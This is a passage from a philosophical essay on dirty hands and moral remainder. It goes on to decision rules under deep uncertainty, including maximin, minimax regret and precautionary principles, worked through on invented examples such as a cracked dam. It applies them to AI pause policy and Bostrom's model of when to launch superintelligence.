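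One way to avoid the contradiction is to hold that necessity can override morality. The order was then morally wrong, but its necessity outweighed the wrong. This is consistent, but it gives up the claim that the leader was morally justified. Another way is to treat the conflict as one within morality. Walzer has written that rights normally prevail but that a "utilitarianism of extremity" takes over in an emergency. But if the rights have given way, it is hard to see why the leader is still guilty of infringing them.

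Distinguishing acting wrongly from wronging someone is more promising. Walzer says that the prisoner does not deserve torture, whatever punishment he may deserve, so he keeps his right against it and can have a complaint against the leader even if the leader ought to have ordered it. These claims are consistent, and Nielsen could accept most of them. They explain why the leader owes the prisoner something, but they do not establish what Walzer wants to show, that the leader is guilty and ought to face a penalty. The example of the second executioner does not establish this either, because he already believes that he is doing wrong, and Nielsen would deny that the leader should believe this of himself.

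### Failures nobody could avoid

The American philosopher Lisa Tessman thinks that people sometimes do wrong whatever they choose. Her book *Moral Failure* is about such situations. She explains in *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (Blog of the APA, 2017) that they arise most often when two moral requirements conflict. She gives several examples in *Solace for Unwitting and Unwilling Wrongdoers* (The Philosophers' Magazine). In one, two parents can afford proper treatment for only one of their chronically ill children, so they treat the sicker child and leave the other with debilitating symptoms. In another, an aid worker hands out everything he has and then has to turn away dozens of people still waiting in line. The parents seem to have chosen correctly, but on Tessman's view they have also failed their other child.

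Tessman distinguishes requirements by whether some other good can make up for failing to meet them. If it can, a person who is unable to meet the requirement may be released from it. But if the loss is serious and irreparable and no other value compensates for it, the requirement still binds, even on someone who cannot meet it. Tessman therefore rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can". She thinks people build their morality around what they care about, and what they care about often needs more protection than they can give.

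Her evidence is largely the anguish people feel afterwards, which she compares to grief. Nobody tells the bereaved to stop grieving, because their grief expresses how much they valued the person they lost, and she thinks anguish over a failure expresses value in a similar way. However, a person can feel terrible about a harm without having done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg on the battlefield without enough anaesthetic. The medic will intensely regret the pain she causes, and she is right not to think that she did wrong. Insisting that the parents should feel guilt, when regret might be enough, assumes what Tessman needs to prove.

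The hardest case for her opponents comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie that she must decide which of her two children will die, and that both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to each child, so neither duty can outweigh the other. Opponents reply that she has a duty to save one child or the other, and that she fulfils it. This seems right about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers, but it is less convincing about Sophie, who has to hand over one of her own children. Still, she could be entitled to feel horror at what the guard made her do without being guilty of it. *Why unavoidable moral wrongdoing is impossible* (Lane, 2025) starts from the intuition that such distress is appropriate but denies that anyone faces unavoidable wrongdoing.

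Tessman's advice on comforting people in distress does not depend entirely on this argument. She warns against telling them it was not their fault, because that dismisses something they rightly care about, and against letting them conclude that they are monsters. She would tell them that they are responsible for a wrong they could not avoid, but have kept their integrity and dignity. Someone who thinks these people did no wrong would have to change the first part of that message, but could still agree that a friend should not hurry them out of their distress.

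### What is owed on each view

Regret is sorrow that something bad happened, such as a fire that destroyed a neighbour's house. Agent-regret is about something one did, and remorse and guilt add the belief that it was wrong. These emotions may feel much the same, and *Cousins of Regret* doubts that the distinctions between them are very deep. But a person can also be guilty without feeling anything, and Walzer and Nielsen disagree about guilt in that sense.

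An apology acknowledges to the victim that he had a claim, and repair is compensation or care. Neither requires that the person who made the choice did wrong. W. D. Ross held that someone who rightly breaks a minor promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the one he let down. Giving a public account means telling the people in whose name one acted what one did and why. The table shows what each position most naturally supports. The entries on apology and repair are partly inferences, because only Walzer discusses penalties at any length.

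| Position | Feeling | Apology and repair | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | Regret; guilt is natural but mistaken | As a matter of decency | A defence of the choice |
| Williams | Agent-regret | Some attempt to make good the harm | Not part of the argument |
| Walzer | Guilt | Penance, and perhaps reparations | An admission of guilt, with punishment if anyone could impose it |
| Tessman | Anguish and a sense of responsibility | Repair, including of the agent's own self-respect | Not part of the argument |

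### Whether remorse shows moral seriousness

Walzer thinks a leader can show he is good enough for politics only by being willing to acknowledge and bear his guilt. A leader who only calculated consequences would be content once he had chosen the best option. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, quotes Stephen de Wijze's similar view that morality contains real conflicts of this kind, so such guilt is not a relic of a primitive moral sense.

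But people may take the stakes seriously without feeling guilty. *How Should One Feel?* (2002) argues that a truly admirable person would not feel guilt or remorse after acting in a moral dilemma, and *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* reports Gilbert Harman's claim that basically moral people may never have serious guilt feelings and still consistently act well. A doctor sorting casualties after an earthquake may feel very little while she works. Explaining to a family afterward why she treated someone else first would be better evidence that she took the stakes seriously than crying would.

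Remorse is also easy to display. Walzer describes the "suffering servant", a leader who lies and sends others to their deaths with a heavy heart, then says that no one can know how much he suffers. Others can't know, because he alone decides what his penalty should be. Walzer suspects such people of masochism or hypocrisy, though he admits that the suspicion is often mistaken. Even when the pain is genuine, talking about it draws attention to the leader and away from the man he ordered tortured.

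A worse danger is that if a leader only has to suffer remorse for a political crime, one who can bear the suffering may commit another. Walzer makes this objection to Max Weber's picture of the politician as a tragic hero, whose crimes are limited only by his capacity for suffering. He prefers the view he finds in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill and then accept execution. On this view, a definite crime should carry a definite penalty, and once the leader has undergone it his hands are clean again. But as Walzer says, hardly anyone is in a position to punish a leader who broke moral rules for reasons of state. A fixed penalty can also create the same danger as remorse, since an assassin who expects his own death to atone for his crime may be readier to kill.

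It therefore matters how often leaders may invoke dirty hands. In 1973 Walzer wrote that it is often right to get one's hands dirty in politics, and one of his examples was a candidate who promises school-building contracts to a dishonest ward boss in return for help winning an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2004 he had restricted the idea to supreme emergencies, which would exclude both the candidate and the leader looking for the bombs. Under the narrower version, it is much harder for a politician to use guilt to excuse what he already intended to do.

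A public account is a better safeguard than private anguish or penance. If a leader has to tell an inquiry what he ordered, what the prisoner turned out to know and what else he had tried, other people can judge whether the torture was necessary. Secrecy can prevent this, and a frightened public may applaud him. He may honestly say that he would give the same order again in the same circumstances, as Jim would, so he should try to prevent them from recurring, whether or not anyone holds him to account. If he faces the same choice a month later and has changed nothing, his remorse counts for very little, even if it is sincere.

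## Decision rules for when probabilities are missing

A leader who explains his orders to an inquiry will have to say how he compared his options. That is difficult if nobody knew the probabilities, and Walzer could not assign any to Britain's wager in 1940. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, but these may favour different options even when everyone agrees on the options and their possible outcomes.

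*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out the framework that these rules share. A person lists her options and the possible states of the world, and judges how good each option would be in each state. She then rejects any option that is dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Hardly anyone disputes this step, but it usually leaves several options. Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable ways to choose among these, but no uniquely best one. Whichever rule she uses, it will give no weight to a danger she didn't think to list.

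### Four rules and a cracked dam

Suppose engineers find cracks in a dam above a town and cannot agree how likely the dam is to fail. The town can move everyone away for good, do nothing, or drain part of the reservoir, which would waste water but make a flood less destructive. These invented figures put every kind of loss on one scale.

| Option | The dam fails | The dam holds |
|---|---|---|
| A: move the town | −40 | −40 |
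| B: do nothing | −100 | 0 |
| C: drain part of the reservoir | −60 | −25 |

No option dominates another, because moving the town is best if the dam fails, doing nothing is best if it holds, and draining is second best in both cases.

Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are −40 for A, −100 for B and −60 for C. It picks A.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested, compares each outcome with the best one available in the same state. The difference is the option's regret in that state, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the dam fails, the best available result is −40, so doing nothing has a regret of −40 − (−100) = 60. If the dam holds, the best result is 0, so moving the town has a regret of 40.

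| Option | Regret if the dam fails | Regret if the dam holds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 25 |

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. Maximin ranks options by how bad their outcomes could get, while minimax regret ranks them by how much better one could have done by choosing differently.

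Expected value requires a probability. If the chance of failure is 0.3, the sums are:

- A: 0.3 × (−40) + 0.7 × (−40) = −40
- B: 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 0 = −30
- C: 0.3 × (−60) + 0.7 × (−25) = −18 − 17.5 = −35.5

This time B is best, so the town should do nothing. B is best when the chance of failure is below about 0.385, C is best between there and about 0.429, and A is best above that. The engineers would therefore need to know the chance quite precisely to settle their argument using expected value.

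Maxmin expected utility is a rule for people who can give a range of probabilities but no single figure. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing, and the figures in the table can serve as utilities here. The person choosing finds each option's lowest expected utility across the range of probabilities, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Suppose the engineers agree that the chance of failure is between 0.2 and 0.4. Expected utility changes at a constant rate as the probability changes, so only 0.2 and 0.4 need checking.

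| Option | Expected value at 0.2 | Expected value at 0.4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| B | 0.2 × (−100) = −20 | 0.4 × (−100) = −40 | −40 |
| C | 0.2 × (−60) + 0.8 × (−25) = −32 | 0.4 × (−60) + 0.6 × (−25) = −39 | −39 |

C wins by only one point. If the top of the range were 0.35, B would win with −35 against −37.25 for C. If it were 0.45, A would win. The rule becomes expected value when the range is a single probability, and maximin when the range runs from 0 to 1.

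### What can be said for each rule

Under minimax regret, removing an option that would not have been selected can change which of the remaining options is. Suppose a court forbids the town to do nothing, which removes B. The best result if the dam holds is now −25, so the largest regret is 15 for A and 20 for C, and the rule selects A instead of C. This is a serious fault in a rule for settling arguments, because anyone who can add a hopeless option to the list may be able to change the result.

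The rule is still useful when experts disagree about how the world works. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to 100 models of the climate and the economy, with no agreed probabilities for which model is right. Each model yields a policy, and the study ranks the policies by how much worse each could turn out to be than the best policy. The study still uses expected values within each model, so the cautious rule applies only where probabilities are missing.

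*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. One urn has fifty of each colour, and nobody knows the mixture in the other. People who can win $100 by naming the colour of a ball often don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the known urn. No single probability explains this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on black must think black has less than an even chance in the other urn. If she also prefers it when betting on red, she must think the same of red, but the two chances have to add up to one. A range of probabilities can explain her preference if she judges each bet by its lowest expected winnings. If she thinks the chance of black in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, her lowest expected winnings there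 are $30 on either colour, compared with $50 from the known urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if she followed this rule. One condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that if two bets are equally attractive, a mixture of them is at least as attractive as either. For example, she could toss a coin to decide which colour to name for the unknown urn, which would give her an even chance of winning whatever the urn contained. But the theorem derives the range from the person's preferences, so the engineers cannot use it to work out whether their range should stop at 0.35 or 0.45, and their decision depends on which it is.

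Replacing the range with one figure would not solve this problem. Dominitz and Manski use "incredible certitude" to describe conclusions that depend on strong assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. Stronger assumptions produce more definite but less credible conclusions. An engineer who insists on 0.3 can tell the town exactly what to do, but the advice is no more credible than that figure.

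*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two possible sources of this kind of caution. One is ambiguity aversion, the view that people without sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight because they are worse. Once the engineers settle on a probability of 0.3, a town councillor who was cautious only because they disagreed should be willing to do nothing, while one who was cautious because a flood would be so terrible may still want to move the town.

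### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but he would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, which is worse than having a bad job in New York, so under maximin he should stay in New York however unlikely a crash is.

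Suppose the New York job is worth 10, the Chicago job 100 and death −1,000,000. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, the Chicago job has an expected value of about 100 − 1 = 99. By expected value, he should take it whenever the chance of a crash is below about one in 11,000. Under maximin, he would stay in New York even if the chance were one in a trillion. Harsanyi calls it extremely irrational to let such a remote possibility govern one's behaviour, and says that people who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or get married.

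The objection is decisive against maximin as a rule for all occasions. It is weaker against someone who uses maximin only under deep uncertainty, because airlines have plenty of evidence about crashes, so the example does not involve that kind of uncertainty. Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin for a special purpose. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it, and he thought they would guard against ending up at the bottom. Harsanyi grants that maximin gives reasonable answers in some situations, but he thinks its choice in those situations is always also best, or nearly best, by expected utility.

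### Gardiner's narrower principle

Many laws and treaties contain a precautionary principle, the idea that people should not wait for proof of a serious danger before acting against it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of AI regulation, quotes the version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which states should not put off cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is uncertain. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but does not provide a way to choose between options.

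In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to turn the idea into a usable rule. He limits maximin to situations that meet three conditions, which he takes from Rawls, and adds a fourth of his own:

1. People have no probabilities for the outcomes, or have good reason to discount those they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee.
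3. The other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they fear are realistic.

The condition that probabilities are missing can be partly met. The engineers have a range of probabilities, which maximin would ignore. Published estimates of the risk from AI run from 0.38 per cent to near certainty, which is a good reason to distrust any one of them. But people who distrust a forecast may still know that an outcome is more likely than a plane crash, and a rule that ignores this leaves out relevant evidence.

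The condition about gains is much harder to meet. If the town moves, it is certain to end up with −40, and if it does nothing and the dam holds, it loses nothing. A town that would be glad to save those 40 points fails the condition. *Egalitarianism as Prudence* doubts that even Rawls's choosers would meet it. Rawls supposes that they want enough goods to carry out their plans of life, but the essay sees no clear reason to carry out a plan other than the enjoyment people expect from it. If they do want that enjoyment, goods beyond what the plan requires could matter to them too.

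When people do meet the condition, they need very little information. Suppose the safe option is worth 0, and the risky one gains *g* if all goes well and loses *L* if disaster occurs. The risky option has the higher expected value only if the chance of disaster is below *g* / (*g* + *L*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 999, that is one in a thousand. Expected value and maximin therefore agree whenever the chance is higher than that, as we would expect from Harsanyi's concession. The principle can still be useful, because a committee may be able to agree that the chance of disaster is above one in a thousand when it can agree on nothing more precise.

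Whether the condition about unacceptable outcomes is met depends on what people are willing to accept, and they must be able to accept the worst outcome of the option maximin selects. Moving the town might ruin its poorest families. If people find that as unacceptable as a flood, Gardiner's principle does not support moving.

The realism condition is meant to exclude fanciful scenarios. Applying it doesn't always require probabilities, since a person can know that a dam with visible cracks might well fail without being able to say how likely that is. The condition is harder to apply to something unfamiliar. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same problem with a rule that protects any AI whose chance of being sentient is above some threshold. Researchers disagree about what would count as a sign of consciousness and whether the usual signs apply to machines,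 so nobody can say with confidence whether a system is above the threshold.

*There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's project altogether. It argues that precaution is a collection of practices that no single decision rule can capture, and that a few practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better than his principle does. That may be true of ordinary caution, but a ship's captain can often slow down while she finds out more. Gardiner's principle is most needed when people must commit before they know more.

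### When every option may end in catastrophe

The hardest test of these rules is a case where the cautious option could also be disastrous. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow advanced AI. The AI might kill everyone, but a pandemic might also kill everyone unless advanced AI stopped it. At most one of the two disasters can happen, and the figures are again only illustrative.

| Option | The AI would be deadly | A pandemic that only AI could stop | Neither |
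|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Do not build | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

The worst outcome is −1,000 for both options, so maximin ranks them equally. Gardiner's principle does not apply, since neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum. Maxmin expected utility also produces a tie if the government considers every probability from 0 to 1.

One way to break the tie is to adapt a refinement that, as Harsanyi mentions, Rawls uses for comparing societies. If the worst-off people in two societies are equally badly off, Rawls compares the second-worst-off. Applied to outcomes, this means comparing 50 with 0, so the government should build, even if the AI were 99 per cent likely to be deadly and the pandemic had one chance in a million. Minimax regret gives the same advice, because the largest regret is 1,000 for building and 1,050 for not building. Following either rule would hardly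 be cautious, since the benefit of 50 decides the matter whatever the chances of catastrophe.

The philosopher Neil Manson objected in 2002 that a precautionary principle can refute itself. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid the remedy. Sharp cuts in carbon emissions, for example, could conceivably cause a depression that leads to nuclear war, and one can imagine a similar chain of events for any policy. Gardiner shared the worry, and his requirement that the outcomes considered be realistic is a good answer to it.

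In *Laws of Fear* (2005), which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle threatens to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between." Limiting the principle to realistic dangers does not answer this objection, because the dangers on each side can be real. Closing nuclear power stations avoids accidents, but people may burn more coal instead. If the principle forbids whatever carries a serious risk, it forbids both closing the stations and keeping them open.

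In the debate about AI consciousness, each side can call its policy the cautious one because each has already decided whose losses to guard against. Some writers want precautions for AI systems in case those systems can suffer. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) starts from the same uncertainty and concludes that people should prioritize reducing risks to human society.

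### Comparing the chances

The most natural reply to Sunstein is to choose the option less likely to end in catastrophe. *The precautionary principle* recommends something close to this when it treats precaution as advice on how to set up a decision. It says people should compare each act with the feasible alternatives and include all possible outcomes, even scientifically uncertain ones. The comparison doesn't require exact probabilities. If the chance of a deadly AI is between 5 and 50 per cent, and the chance of the pandemic is between 0.1 and 2 per cent, building the AI is riskier wherever the true figures lie within those ranges.

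Building can still be the better choice. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 per cent with building and 2 per cent without, building would have an expected value of 0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 50 = −2.5, and not building would have one of 0.02 × (−1,000) = −20. The benefit would outweigh the three extra percentage points of risk. Someone who always minimises the chance of catastrophe would have to give up any benefit, however large, to lower that chance even slightly.

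Martin Peterson has shown that precautionary rules of this kind conflict with other plausible requirements of rational choice. Defenders replied that his results do not apply when probabilities are missing or values cannot be compared, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to both cases. So comparing the chances is a good guide when they differ greatly, but it can't be the whole rule. It also doesn't help when the ranges overlap, as they would if the chance of the pandemic could be anything up to 20 per cent. Whether a large benefit can justify accepting a risk to everyone's life is a separate dispute.

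### Reversible steps and the value of waiting

Another response is to prefer reversible steps. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises the economic case for this, which goes back to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in 1974. They argued that when an act is irreversible and its results are uncertain, being able to choose differently once more is known has value, which they called quasi-option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, because both give up the chance to wait.

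Suppose a government may flood a valley for a reservoir. Flooding is worth 30 if the valley contains nothing rare, but −50 if it destroys a valuable plant that grows nowhere else. The chance that the plant is there is one in four. Flooding now has an expected value of 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 50 = 10, which looks better than leaving the valley alone. A survey would find the plant if it is there, but would delay the project for a year, lowering the value by 2 whether or not the plant is found. If the government surveys first and floods the valley only if the plant is absent, the expected value is 0.75 × 30 − 2 = 20.5.

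Expected-value reasoning misses this when the calculation leaves out the later choice. *Metis AI* blames the method itself, arguing that it treats a decision as a single calculation. But once the survey is included, waiting has the highest expected value, unless the survey can't find the plant, the loss from delay exceeds 12.5, or a neighbour will flood the valley in the meantime.

This helps when both choices risk catastrophe, because a government that waits can still build the AI next year but cannot undo building a deadly one. The benefit of delay therefore has to be weighed against the chance that the other catastrophe happens during the delay, which may be much smaller than the chance that it ever happens. If the pandemic had a 2 per cent chance spread evenly over a century, waiting five years would expose people to a risk of about 0.1 per cent. This is the best answer to the charge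 of paralysis, but it supports a delay in which people expect to learn something much more than it supports a permanent ban, under which the full 2 per cent would count.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues along these lines for stopping early. Nobody knows at what point further progress would become catastrophic, so the paper proposes conservative limits that take effect before anyone has trained a dangerous system. It also says even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate global enforcement. That is plausible if the alternative is much safer, but the 10 per cent figure alone doesn't establish this. The paper does say leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths.

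*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a similar gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even if the book's title is true of present methods, the case for a treaty needs two further claims: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue far less fully for these claims.

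Waiting may not keep options open if others do not wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses during a rapid rise in AI capabilities that would take 18 months at full speed. If the leading developer and its follower both pause for 24 months and keep to the agreement, the estimated probability of global catastrophe is 6.7 per cent. If only the leader pauses, it has at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the probability is 29 per cent even with the best timing. If the rise would take 36 months at full speed, the probability is 26.1 per cent when both pause and 49 per cent when only the leader does.

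*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that a pause lowers the total danger only while the safety knowledge people gain each month reduces the danger by more than that month adds. These results depend on assumed hazards, so they are only as good as forecasts as those assumptions are. They are more useful for showing that a pause has to produce safety research and bind the competitors.

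### Precaution applied to advanced AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI as a possible threat to human existence. Its main reason is that proof of the danger may come too late. It cites the small island states that asked for action on climate change in 1991, when the evidence was weaker than it is now, and whose spokesman said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The paper also proposes requiring developers to fully understand their products' dangers before putting them on the market, though it acknowledges that shifting the burden of proof this way does not yet have enough international support.

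The study answers Sunstein with his own work. He accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and thinks a large margin of safety makes sense for them if regulators choose the least costly means. This is a fair reply to the critics the study discusses, who warn that regulation would sacrifice innovation and economic growth. Those losses are real but not catastrophic, so precaution can favour regulation. The reply does not cover the case in which slowing AI down leaves people exposed to another catastrophe, because the principle would then apply to both options.

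In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that general intelligence may be dangerous to any species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without it, whereas humans have existed for about 300,000 and already have the means to destroy themselves. He takes precaution to mean that developers of artificial general intelligence must show that its risks are manageable, and that their opponents don't have to prove otherwise. He does not conclude that governments should prohibit the technology.

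Klotz says the most compelling objection he faces is that a sufficiently advanced intelligence could prevent extinction by deflecting asteroids or curing diseases. He replies that no species has yet shown it can do this. He adds that intelligence also creates new dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that these have so far emerged faster than ways to control them.

This is the right kind of answer because it compares the chances of catastrophe on each side. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from a single species, which has not yet destroyed itself. The age of the horseshoe crab is also little help in judging whether a new AI system would make the next century safer.

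He also needs a reason to place the burden of proof on developers alone, since people who want to stop AI are taking a risk too. Reversibility could be that reason. If the burden falls on whoever proposes a step that others cannot undo, developers must meet it before they build, and a government that only delays them has less to prove. A government that wanted to ban the technology permanently would have to show that people could do without it in every future emergency.

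## Accepting a risk to everyone's life for a large benefit

Advanced AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill most of the people now alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that for those people, a benefit this large could be worth a high risk of extinction. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, though Bostrom deliberately leaves the term undefined.

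Yampolskiy and others have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. A person can stay safe from Russian roulette by not playing, but Bostrom points out that nobody is safe without superintelligence, since about 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery may kill him on the operating table, but if it succeeds he gains many years of better health.

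### The 97 per cent threshold

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If it is never launched, he assumes people now alive have 40 years left on average, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

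Let x be the probability of failure. Launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

If success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. Bostrom also multiplies each year by a weight for its quality, so the threshold rises if life after the launch would be better as well as longer.

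| Years left after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Irving estimates about a 50 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. At that risk, launching would raise life expectancy if success meant 1,400 more years, but lower it if success meant 60 years of the same quality.

The 97 per cent threshold also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Suppose people value a year of life 3 per cent less for every year they must wait for it, a rate Bostrom treats as medium. Then 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years now and 40 are worth about 18, so the threshold falls to about 44 per cent.

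### How long to wait

A patient can also ask whether to wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of failure falls by a fixed proportion each year as researchers learn to make AI safer, but one person in forty dies during each year of waiting. Another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of failure by more than the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The best delay is

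t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the expression in square brackets is about 2.68 and its logarithm is 0.99, so the best delay is about 9.4 years. If the expression is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

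| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

This table has 31.4 years where the one in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, recalculated Bostrom's table and found that 14.3 was a mistake.

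Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people die during the delay and the survivors are hardly any safer. When it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and progress is moderate.

At the best launch date, after the delay of 9.4 years, the chance of killing everyone is still about 19 per cent. Bostrom recognises that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, so he also models risk-averse people. If they discount the future at 3 per cent and expect life to be twice as good after the launch, they should wait 8.4 years and then accept a risk of about 21 per cent.

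The model overestimates deaths during a short delay. If one person in forty died each year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die annually. The actual figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day), because most people's risk of dying is low until they are old. Suppose the risk from AI is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would cut it by two percentage points, while about 0.8 per cent of people would die that year. Waiting would be better for life expectancy, and would probably stay better for several years, whereas the table gives eight months.

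### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to deploy, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent a year or less after that. A pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk roughly in half. That is the best length if the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent, because further waiting would add too little safety to make up for the deaths in the meantime and the postponed benefits.

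Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. In many of his scenarios, speeding up the earlier stage would be best because researchers could start work on the finished system sooner. He would also have developers launch earlier if the system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them.

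The advice depends heavily on assumed rates of progress. If researchers need years of work on weaker systems before they can make a powerful one safe, hurrying through that stage would be a serious mistake. The plan also requires somebody with a finished system to hold it back, which may be difficult with rivals close behind. Bostrom himself lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when a pause would do more good. Work may move to secret or military projects, and a temporary halt may become a permanent ban.

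### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It covers only the interests of existing people and leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. In the forum discussion, he added that he would not defend this standpoint as correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more complicated view, like one party in a "moral parliament".

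In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it allows Bostrom to disown the reckless policy that readers will take from the paper. The charge is a little unfair, since the restriction is in the paper's title and working out what a moral view implies is normal work for a philosopher. But Bostrom's conclusion simply states that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and people will repeat the analogy without the restriction. When Kulveit, a commenter on the forum, predicted this, Bostrom agreed that it was plausible.

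The analogy also assumes there is no other treatment. Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would change his results. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might be best to launch in 50 years, when AI would be much safer. He models this possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is, as one commenter complained.

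Other commenters objected that a few people might use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which would be worse than death. The benefits might also go only to the rich. If 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would barely change, and hardly any risk would be worth taking.

### Future generations

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice, which makes extinction far worse because it prevents every later generation. Bostrom used to write mainly from the impersonal standpoint, and he describes his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* as showing that even very long delays in technology could be best if they reduced the risk of extinction. The two papers are consistent because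 they apply different standards. Together they suggest that the choice of standard matters more than almost any number in the models.

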